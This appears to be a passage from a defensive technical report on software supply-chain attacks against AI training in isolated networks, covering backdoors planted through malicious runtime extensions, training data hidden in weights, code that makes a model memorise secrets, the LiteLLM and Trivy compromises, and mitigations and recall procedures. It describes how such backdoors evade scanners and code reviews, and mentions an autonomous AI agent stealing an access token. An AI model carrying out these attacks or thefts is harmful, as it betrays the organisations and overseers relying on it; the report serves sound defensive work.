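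*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) reviews how tampered randomness can affect training. In earlier experiments, tampering lowered a model's accuracy on particular classes or made the model look more resistant to manipulated inputs than it was. The paper also examines 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries and finds none that runs a full set of statistical tests on its random number generators. Most check little more than whether a given seed produces the expected sequence.

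Prabhu and colleagues also built a program that replaces insecure random number generators in PyTorch, which slows jobs moderately. Testing the numbers while a job runs slows it much more. Passing such tests would not rule out tampering, because an attacker who secretly picks the seed gets numbers that look perfectly random.

### A backdoor from one poisoned image

A model with a backdoor works normally except when an input contains a certain trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in 2021 that malicious code can also plant one by changing how the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is calculated. The stored dataset stays clean, so inspecting it does not reveal the backdoor.

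In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) put the malicious code in an extension to the runtime, the software that runs a model's calculations on a particular chip. Runtimes accept extensions from outside developers because no runtime can support every chip by itself. The researchers trained a small image classifier on three standard collections of pictures, each collection containing one poisoned image. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer.

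| Image collection | Ordinary runtime | Runtime with the malicious extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points. Two filters that search training data for poisoned examples detected at least 96% of them on CIFAR-10 when 2.5% of the images were poisoned, but they missed the single image every time.

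The attack needs an accomplice outside the runtime to add a hidden mark to the poisoned image and get it into the training data. To reach an isolated network, the attacker would have to get both a package and an image across the gap, although the image could arrive in a public dataset. ONNX Runtime, which Rahaman and colleagues used, gives extensions unusually wide access during training, while PyTorch gives them less. The researchers tested these backdoors only on image classifiers, which are far smaller than current language models.

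Removing the malicious package doesn't remove a backdoor from the model, and ordinary performance tests may not reveal the backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers planted backdoors in AI agents through poisoned data, and the agents completed their tasks as well as clean ones. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safe file formats and model scanners can't detect a behaviour stored in the weights.

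### Private images in a released model

In 2017, Song and colleagues showed that malicious training code can store training examples in a model's weights, where anyone who knows the method can retrieve them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, describes this as easy for whoever controls the training. But ordinary compression of the model could destroy the stored data.

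Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, developed a sturdier version. One of their scenarios is a secure facility that releases trained models after an inspection but never the data. They tampered with a set of training tools so that it hid 100 training images in an image classifier. They then recovered the images almost perfectly from the finished model alone, in less than a second.

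The stored images survived changes that organisations commonly make before a release. Their content was still identifiable after the model's weights were compressed to 8-bit numbers. The images lost some colour when 30% of the weights were removed, and further training added noise, but faces were still recognisable. The images were only 64 pixels wide, and the model could hold about 146 of them at the default setting.

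Kim and colleagues conclude that the altered weights look statistically normal. Their figures support this for two of the three datasets, but for the third, the standard deviation of the weights fell by half, from 0.214 to 0.106. A reviewer could have noticed this by comparing the model with clean ones trained in the same way, but few reviewers would have such models.

The researchers also gave the tampered tools to 30 final-year software students as part of a training task. Five tried to inspect the code, and one of them found the malicious part with help from a language model. The students knew little about deep learning, so the result is weak evidence of how well professional reviewers would do.

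### Passwords that a language model memorises

An organisation may keep its model's weights private but let outsiders ask the model questions. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, assuming that training takes place behind an air gap. The malicious code is in the custom Python files that come with some models. It searches the training text for passwords, access keys and similar secrets and makes the model memorise them, so that the attacker can later get them by asking the model.

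The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets, making up about 0.37% of the text. After training Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each dataset, they recovered 98% to 100% of the secrets, character for character. The model's scores on its normal tasks were at most 3% lower than after clean training. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, the researchers recovered 67% of them from this model and 85% from a larger one.

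Training took 13.8% longer, which an engineer might notice by comparing it with a clean run. Four scanning tools raised no alerts, and neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.6 Sol identified the attack in a total of 30 code reviews. Li and colleagues think a person might still find it by carefully tracing how data flows through the code.

### Real sabotage of AI training

The closest real case involved an insider rather than a package. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models. According to Marketing-Interactive, the intern was angry at how the team shared its resources, and attacked a research project's training jobs in June and July 2024 by writing and changing code. ByteDance said that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected,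 according to the South China Morning Post.

Unlike the author of a poisoned package, an insider can watch the results behind an air gap and adjust the attack.

### Five limits and what they cost

An organisation can reduce the damage without knowing which package is malicious. The table lists five ways to do so.

| Limit | Harm it mainly reduces | Main cost | How a failure would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
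| Separate machines for building software, preparing data and handling weights | Theft of data or weights by packages that never needed them | More hardware and slower transfers | A build machine connects to stored data or weights |
| Few permissions | Changes to data, models and results outside the compromised job | Jobs fail until someone grants a missing permission | A file changes that no approved job should have changed |
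| No standing credentials | Spread to other machines and projects | A service that issues short-lived credentials | Someone uses a credential from the wrong machine or after its job has ended |
| Repeating computations with independent software | Altered training and results, and some backdoors | A second set of software and extra computing time | Possibly not at all, if both sets contain the malicious package |
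| Review of everything that leaves | Private data in released models and files | Staff time and slower releases | Private data turns up outside |

### Separate machines and few permissions

If tasks run on separate machines, a package that extracts text from documents cannot access the weights, and a build tool cannot access private data. But training needs both the data and the weights, and the malicious code in the training experiments above ran where both were available. Separation therefore works best if the training machines have only the packages that training needs, and tools for charts, documents and experiment reports run elsewhere.

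Further training on a separate machine can also weaken a planted behaviour. In another of their experiments, Rahaman and colleagues made language models give secret answers to certain questions. The behaviour began to fade after ten further passes through clean data. A compromised runtime could plant it again, so this final training would have to take place on separate hardware. The researchers consider this unrealistic for ordinary companies, but a laboratory might find it worthwhile for its most important models. The separation achieves nothing if the second machine installs the same malicious extension from the shared mirror.

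Each job should run under its own account and be able to read only its own dataset and write only to its output folder. It should not be able to change installed software, erase its logs or connect to machines it doesn't need. Otherwise, a package in one researcher's experiment could alter everyone's results.

These permissions don't control what a package does inside its own job. The malicious extension ran with an ordinary user's permissions and opened no network connections. Rahaman and colleagues suggest a trusted layer that would give each extension access only to the parts of the calculation it needs, but have not built it. The layer would have to distinguish abuse from normal optimisation, which uses many of the same operations, without losing the speed that makes extensions worthwhile.

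For now, an organisation can turn off extension interfaces it doesn't use and refuse models that need custom code. Refusing custom code would have stopped the password attack, but Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required it.

### No standing credentials

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a credential-stealing release of LiteLLM. An air gap would have kept that release from sending keys out, but malicious code can still use any access keys in a program's environment variables to reach other machines in the network.

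The organisation should give each job a credential that opens only one dataset and one output folder and expires when the job ends. Malicious code that the job imports can still use the credential while the job runs, but only for what the job itself is allowed to do. A training run that lasts for weeks has to renew its credential regularly, so a fault in the service that issues credentials can interrupt expensive work.

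Passwords and keys in the training text need the same care. Li and colleagues recommend removing them before training so that the model cannot memorise them. This should happen on the machine that prepares the data, before the training packages can read it. An automatic search will miss some, so the organisation should also replace any key it finds.

### Repeating a computation with independent software

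Recomputing a doubtful result helps only if the second calculation avoids the suspect package, because a shared mirror can put the same error on every machine, as fast16 could. The second set of software should use a different framework if possible, with packages the laboratory has built separately from source.

This takes little work for test scores. The laboratory can save the model's individual answers and have a second person write a short program that counts them using only Python's standard library. This would expose the altered averaging function from the earlier example. If a package might have altered the answers themselves, the laboratory has to run the model again on the second set of software.

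Repeating a whole training run would roughly double the computation, so Rahaman and colleagues suggest rerunning a sample of steps on an independent runtime. For example, a laboratory could save the state of training at regular points that divide the run into 1,000 intervals. After training ends, it could rerun 30 of them, chosen at random, using the original data. This would add about 3% to the computation.

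If the malicious code altered every interval, one rerun could reveal it. If it altered only ten, the sample would include at least one of them about 26% of the time, and if it altered one, the chance would be 3%. The laboratory should pick the intervals only after training, so that malicious code can't use the selection to avoid altering them. It should also always check the starting weights and the final interval, because some of the experiments involved hiding data at the beginning or end of training.

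To compare the two calculations, the laboratory must use the same data order and random numbers in both, preferably from a source outside the job. Even then, the results won't match exactly, because two uncompromised sets of software round numbers differently. Rahaman and colleagues hid a message in a model's weights without changing any weight by more than half a millionth, a difference a reviewer could easily mistake for rounding. A rerun is more likely to expose malicious code that keeps steering the training, but none of these studies tested how well reruns work.

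### Reviewing everything that leaves

The less an organisation exports, the less room there is for hidden data, and a short table of test scores can hold far less than a model. The message that Rahaman and colleagues hid was only 14 bits long, enough to identify five training settings from short lists of likely values. They recovered it without error after all 57 training runs, and it survived further training and the removal of up to half the weights.

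The researchers used 1,024 weights for each bit. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 850 kilobytes, enough for thousands of access keys, though they did not test a message that large.

A reviewer should check the structure of every outgoing file, because data can also be stored outside the weights. An attacker has already hidden malware this way in models offered for download. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of about 3.3 million public model repositories that found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker put a Windows remote-control program after the last block of weights in GGUF files, a common format for models that people run on their own computers.

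Malicious code on an isolated network could use the same space to carry data out. To prevent this, the reviewer can copy only the expected blocks of weights and settings into a new file, using a program that the training job can't alter.

Copying the weights doesn't remove data stored in their values. Reducing their precision destroys the simplest kind of hidden data, but not the images or the 14-bit message. Kim and colleagues suggest rearranging the weights in a way that moves the hidden data without changing the model's answers. They didn't test this, and an attacker might be able to work out the new arrangement.

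If the weights stay inside but outsiders can question the model, its answers need review too. An automatic filter tested by Li and colleagues blocked 77% of answers that contained plainly written secrets, but only 6% once the code had disguised them. Rahaman and colleagues recovered all five training settings with nine questions, so limiting the number of questions would not have stopped them.

Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single example can influence the model much, offers stronger protection. In the password experiment, it prevented the recovery of any secrets but removed more than half the improvement gained from training on the private data. The malicious code could also have switched it off, because both ran in the same job.

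A laboratory can make a leak easier to notice by adding a few fake access keys to the training data. The keys should grant no access, but trying one on a connected service should raise an alarm. An alarm would be strong evidence that training data had leaked, but it might come months after the leak if the attacker waits before trying a key.

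## Recording imports and recalling a bad package

Some malicious packages will pass every check, and the organisation will find out only when an outsider publishes a warning. It then has to find every copy, and how long that takes depends mostly on what its operators recorded when they imported the package. The usual record is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components.

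### What an SBOM contains

The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. This is a shortened CycloneDX entry for a wheel of an invented package, scorestats:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "scorestats",
  "version": "3.2.1",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/scorestats@3.2.1",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "8c1f...e07a"}],
  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "MIT"}}]
}
```

The `purl`, or package URL, combines the index, name and version into one identifier that a program can look up in a database of known problems. The file also lists each component's dependencies.

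Suppose scorestats is the averaging package from the earlier example, and 3.2.1 is the release with the credential stealer and the altered function. Every line of the entry is still correct, since the hash is that of the malicious file. An SBOM lists a poisoned package like any other, so it can't keep anything out of the network. It becomes useful after a warning, when somebody needs to find out whether the network has scorestats 3.2.1, and where.

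An ordinary SBOM covers only the first half of that question, because it describes software and not the machines that run it. The laboratory also has to record which machines, container images and training jobs used each package. For packages it builds itself, it must also record the corresponding public release, because their hashes won't match PyPI's.

The record should also include when the staging machine downloaded each file. Public warnings often use installation time to define who is affected. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), for example, tells people to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March 2026. A training machine that installed the same file from an internal mirror three weeks later would fall outside that window but still have the malware.

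### Compiled libraries missing from the list

Most tools that generate SBOMs read packages' dependency lists, so they miss the compiled libraries that build tools copy into wheels. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) gives the example of Pillow, a popular image library whose wheel contains 16 of these compiled libraries. Common scanners such as Syft and Grype detect none of them. They would also miss the backdoored liblzma if it were copied into a wheel this way.

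In a white paper on these "phantom dependencies", Larson (2025) traces the term to a 2023 report by the security company Endor Labs. Larson's solution, PEP 770, which Python's developers accepted in April 2025, puts the missing information in the wheel itself. It reserves a folder called `sboms` among the wheel's descriptive files. When a build tool copies a library into the wheel, it can write an SBOM there with the library's name, version and origin. Installers have to copy the folder along with the package, so a scanner can read it later on the training machine.

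Auditwheel, the tool that copies libraries into most Linux wheels, has adopted the standard. In *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, Larson counted more than 300 PyPI projects with such files later that year. PyPI has around 740,000 projects, but most are pure Python and have no compiled libraries to declare. Wheels published before the change, including PyTorch 2.6.0, will never have the files.

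The information is also only as reliable as the build that produced it. An attacker who controls the build pipeline can leave a library out, and PyPI is not required to check the information.

For older wheels, operators can unzip each file and list the compiled libraries inside. They should search by file name, not hash, because auditwheel edits the libraries it copies, which changes their hashes. It also renames them, but each new name starts with the original, so a search for `liblzma` still works.

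### How accurate SBOM tools are for Python

Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, tested four SBOM tools on 200 popular Python projects. They installed each project's dependencies with pip in an empty environment, then compared the tools' lists with what pip had installed.

| Tool | Installed packages that the tool listed | Listed packages that pip had installed | Correct versions, among matching packages |
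| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66% | 44% | 70% |
| GitHub | 57% | 34% | 22% |
| Syft | 34% | 13% | 31% |
| Trivy | 32% | 20% | 27% |

Even the best tool missed a third of the packages, and more than half of the packages it listed weren't installed. Across all the Python projects in the wider study, only about 58% of the package names found by GitHub's or Microsoft's tool were found by both, and the overlap was smaller when the versions also had to match.

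Much of the trouble comes from the files the tools had to read. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 entries without a version in GitHub's Python SBOMs. In 62% of them, the project's requirements file named the package but gave no version, and in the rest, that file didn't mention the package. A missing version makes warnings much less useful. When the researchers looked up version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a build tool, a public database returned two vulnerabilities. Without the version, it returned six, and the user would have to work out which applied.

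Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, wrote small test programs with known dependencies and ran five tools on them. In Python, Syft and Trivy passed only the test with a pinned version, because by default they don't guess unspecified versions. Another tool, cdxgen, guessed and added wrong versions to its list. In a recall, a wrong version is worse than a blank because a search for the malicious version will miss the machine without any sign of a problem.

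*SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) catalogues failures, including tools that ignored lock files altogether. Tools can also get package names wrong. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) points out that programs import the package opencv-python as `cv2`, so a tool that reads source code may list a name that doesn't exist on PyPI.

The results improve sharply when the tools read suitable lock files, including those of the Python tool Poetry. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that Syft and Trivy can then produce identical, accurate and complete lists. A laboratory that pins everything it imports already has such files. It can also list what is installed on each machine with `pip freeze`, whose output Bhuiyan and colleagues used as the correct answer when they scored the tools.

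None of the five tools that Reichmann and colleagues tested detected code that a programmer had copied into a project from elsewhere, or a Python program's use of the operating system's C library. Official bodies disagree on whether an SBOM should include such code.

The SBOM tool needs the same checks as any other import. Reichmann and colleagues used Trivy 0.69.3. The next version, 0.69.4, was a malicious release that TeamPCP published in March 2026.

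### Models and datasets

Both formats can also describe AI models and datasets, CycloneDX since 2023 and SPDX since 2024. A model's entry can give the hash of its weights, the model it was adapted from and the datasets used to train it.

Reichmann and colleagues define a component as outside material that reaches the product as executable code or runs with it. This definition is reasonable for ordinary software but leaves out datasets, prompt templates and weights in the safetensors format. A laboratory should list all three, because an attacker can change what a model does through an image in a public dataset or a line in a template. None of the studies above tested how accurately tools list models or data, so for now a person should write these entries or at least check them.

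### What governments require

The usual American reference for an SBOM's contents is a 2021 list of minimum elements from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The elements are each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies, along with the SBOM's author and date. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected 10,000 SBOMs from GitHub, and none had every element because all lacked suppliers' names. In August 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a draft revision that would add each component's hash. Hashes would help with recalls, since different files can share a name and version.

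A 2022 US policy required federal agencies to get software producers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026. Each agency now decides what to ask for and can request an SBOM.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, they must also have an SBOM for each product, but it need cover only the top-level dependencies. An SBOM for PyTorch could meet that minimum without listing MarkupSafe, an indirect dependency. The law covers products on the EU market, so it requires nothing from a volunteer who gives a package away without making money from it, or from a laboratory that uses its software only internally.

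An organisation could satisfy all these rules and still be unable to say which of its training machines has a given wheel.

### A recall in an isolated network

Suppose a laboratory transfers packages every Wednesday afternoon, with no waiting period and no check for withdrawn releases. The table shows what could have happened with LiteLLM 1.107.0. Only the two PyPI times are real, and they come from PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users.

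| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Wednesday 21 October, 11:39 | The malicious release appears on PyPI |
| 12:00 | The staging machine downloads it |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks it |
| 16:00 | Operators carry it across the gap, and the mirror starts to offer it |
| Thursday 22 October, 09:00 | The first of 12 training machines installs it |
| 10:00 | A colleague on the connected side reads the public warning |
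| Wednesday 28 October, 16:00 | The warning enters the network with the next transfer |
| 16:30 | An administrator blocks the release on the mirror |
| 17:30 | A search finds the 12 machines and three container images |
| Friday 30 October, 17:00 | Staff finish rebuilding the machines |
| Monday 2 November, 12:00 | Staff replace the last of the credentials |

PyPI offered the release for less than two hours, but the mirror offered it for a week, almost a hundred times as long. The recall ends twelve days after PyPI blocked the file, and for more than six of those days the warning is waiting for the next transfer.

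That wait is easy to avoid. A warning consists of a package name, a version and perhaps a hash, so somebody can read it over the phone to an administrator, who types it in. Administrators should be able to block a package quickly this way, but any replacement version should go through the normal checks.

The connected side can also do the first search for bad packages. The staging machine downloaded every file in the mirror, so its log is a complete list of what the laboratory has imported. A program there can compare the list with new warnings every hour without exporting anything from the isolated network. An attacker who breaks into the staging machine could alter the log, so the isolated network should keep its own copy.

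The search inside the network then has to include packages installed only as dependencies of other packages. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names five AI tools that can bring in LiteLLM this way, including MLflow, which many teams use to track experiments. Copies can also remain in container images, backups and installer caches. SOCRadar notes that the cache of the installer uv can survive a rebuild, which may put the malware back into the new environment.

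Hashes are more useful than version numbers when staff choose an earlier version to restore. After the March attack, LiteLLM published the start of the hash for each of 20 earlier PyPI releases that it had compared with the source code. A laboratory that had recorded hashes could check its copies against that list.

### Files that survive uninstallation

Uninstalling a package with pip deletes the files that came with it but leaves anything the malware created afterwards. The March version of LiteLLM installed a backdoor called `sysmon.py` in the user's settings folder and registered it as a service that starts automatically. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two startup files in the October attack, a `.pth` file that stole credentials and a `sitecustomize.py` backdoor. PyTorchKR tells users to delete the malicious files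 before reinstalling LiteLLM with pip.

Checking for the malware can set it off. In March, LiteLLM told users to run `pip show litellm`. Pip is a Python program, so this command starts Python, which runs any malicious startup file in that environment. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked passwords, therefore warns people not to run Python or pip on a machine that might have the October release.

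A safer method is to shut the machine down, connect its disk to a clean machine and search for the files with a tool that isn't written in Python. Investigators should keep a copy of the disk. Staff should then wipe and rebuild the original machine rather than try to clean it, because a list of known malicious files may be incomplete.

### Replacing credentials

The order in which staff replace credentials matters. A mistake in an earlier clean-up made the March attack on Trivy possible. According to SOCRadar, an autonomous AI agent stole a powerful access token from Trivy's developers in late February. The developers replaced their credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attacker may have been able to see some of the new ones. TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish its malicious version on 19 March.

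In an isolated network, staff should rebuild the infected machines first, then issue new credentials from a clean machine and cancel all the old ones together. They can disconnect the infected machines from the rest of the network until they rebuild them. An air gap makes replacing the credentials less urgent, since the stolen ones probably haven't reached the attacker. Staff still need to replace them, because the malware may have used them to reach other machines or hidden them in a file that later leaves the network.

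### Models trained in the meantime

Rebuilding a machine doesn't undo any effect the bad package had on a model trained there while it was installed. The laboratory has to decide whether to keep the model, and for that it needs a record of which packages each training job used.

The safest choice is to restore the last copy saved before the installation and repeat the training from there. In the example, about 150 hours passed between the first installation and the block. If a job used 1,000 chips throughout, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, repeating that work would cost about $300,000. It would also delay every project waiting for the model.

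That would be hard to justify for the October version of LiteLLM, because it was a credential stealer whose backdoor could not receive commands behind the air gap. The laboratory could reasonably keep the model, hold back any release and rerun a sample of the training on clean software.

If the package could alter calculations, or if nobody has fully analysed it, the laboratory should treat every copy of the model saved after the installation as suspect. The same applies to any model adapted from one of those copies or trained on their output. The laboratory can identify all of these models only if its records show which model came from which.

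### How long it took to work out who was exposed in March

On connected networks, it can take months to find out who lost data. TeamPCP collected secrets from 19 to 24 March 2026, but the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK did not publish its list of exposed organisations until 11 August, 140 days after the malicious LiteLLM releases. CloudSEK derived the list of more than 2,500 names from about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured.

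CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that it first assigned each file to an organisation using details of the build pipeline, such as the machine name and the email domains of the people who changed the code. It then worked out the owner again from the logs. It left out any result where the two disagreed, and otherwise used the lower of the two confidence ratings. A match means that a file probably came from an organisation's systems, not that anyone used the credentials in it. SOCRadar published an excerpt that lists Volkswagen with 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets.

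The security company Hudson Rock obtained the stolen archive separately. Its analysis in InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) attributes 118,829 records of pipeline runs to 2,488 company domains. This is close to CloudSEK's figure, but both companies probably analysed the same stolen files, so the agreement is weak evidence that the files are complete.

Both companies' headlines are misleading about the cause. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisations' records and found that 95% had first appeared before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The earliest was from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build. Most of the 2,500 organisations were therefore exposed through Trivy. The number exposed through LiteLLM is unknown, since the remaining 5% leaves out anyone who had already lost data through Trivy and then installed LiteLLM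 as well. (Hudson Rock's 118,829 records are very close to PyPI's count of LiteLLM downloads, but the dates suggest that this is a coincidence.)

Other details differ by source. SOCRadar counted only records that named a service and found 462 organisations that used the build service GitLab. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) counts 1,064 in almost the same set. It also says that most victims didn't know about the theft until CloudSEK published its list, but gives no evidence. The companies behind these reports all sell security products, and CloudSEK would not say whether it had warned the organisations before naming them.

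Some victims may never find out, because many of the files contain working passwords but no company name, email address or server name to show whom to warn. Names can also mislead. In one case, an email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Somebody offered the stolen data for sale on Telegram, and SOCRadar reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from the campaign.

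An organisation with complete logs of its builds could have checked in March whether it had run the malicious Trivy or LiteLLM versions. An isolated laboratory depends on such logs even more, because if malware can't send anything out, researchers won't find a stolen archive, and the laboratory's own records will be the only evidence of what the malware reached.

### Nobody outside to notice

Many of the attacks in earlier sections were discovered because one user among thousands noticed something odd. After the crash at FutureSearch in March, the findings reached several large developer forums within the hour, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

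An isolated network has far fewer people who might notice a malicious package. Suppose one installation in 10,000 leads someone to investigate a fault and find the malware. About 12 people would find it from the 119,000 downloads that PyPI counted in March, but a laboratory with 200 machines would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The laboratory's engineers also can't search the web for the error message or ask online whether others have seen it.

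The laboratory still benefits from outside observers of a popular package, provided their warnings reach it. Outside observers help less with malware that behaves differently inside the laboratory, because they will never see that behaviour. They help just as little with packages that the laboratory has modified, because no outsider has the same code.

The laboratory can partly make up for this by giving staff an easy way to report slow logins, crashes and small changes in results, and by having someone investigate the reports. Freund found the xz backdoor by investigating a half-second delay. An approved route for sending a suspicious package to outside specialists would also help. The package came from the internet, so exporting an unmodified copy from the staging machine reveals little more than that the laboratory uses it.

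Another option is to keep a test machine on the connected side with public data, fake credentials and the same packages as the training machines. It would run typical jobs for as long as the packages stay in use, with its clock set several weeks ahead. If a package is set to contact a server after a certain date, the test machine may reveal this before that date arrives inside the network. It would not expose code that stays inactive until it finds something present only on the real training machines.
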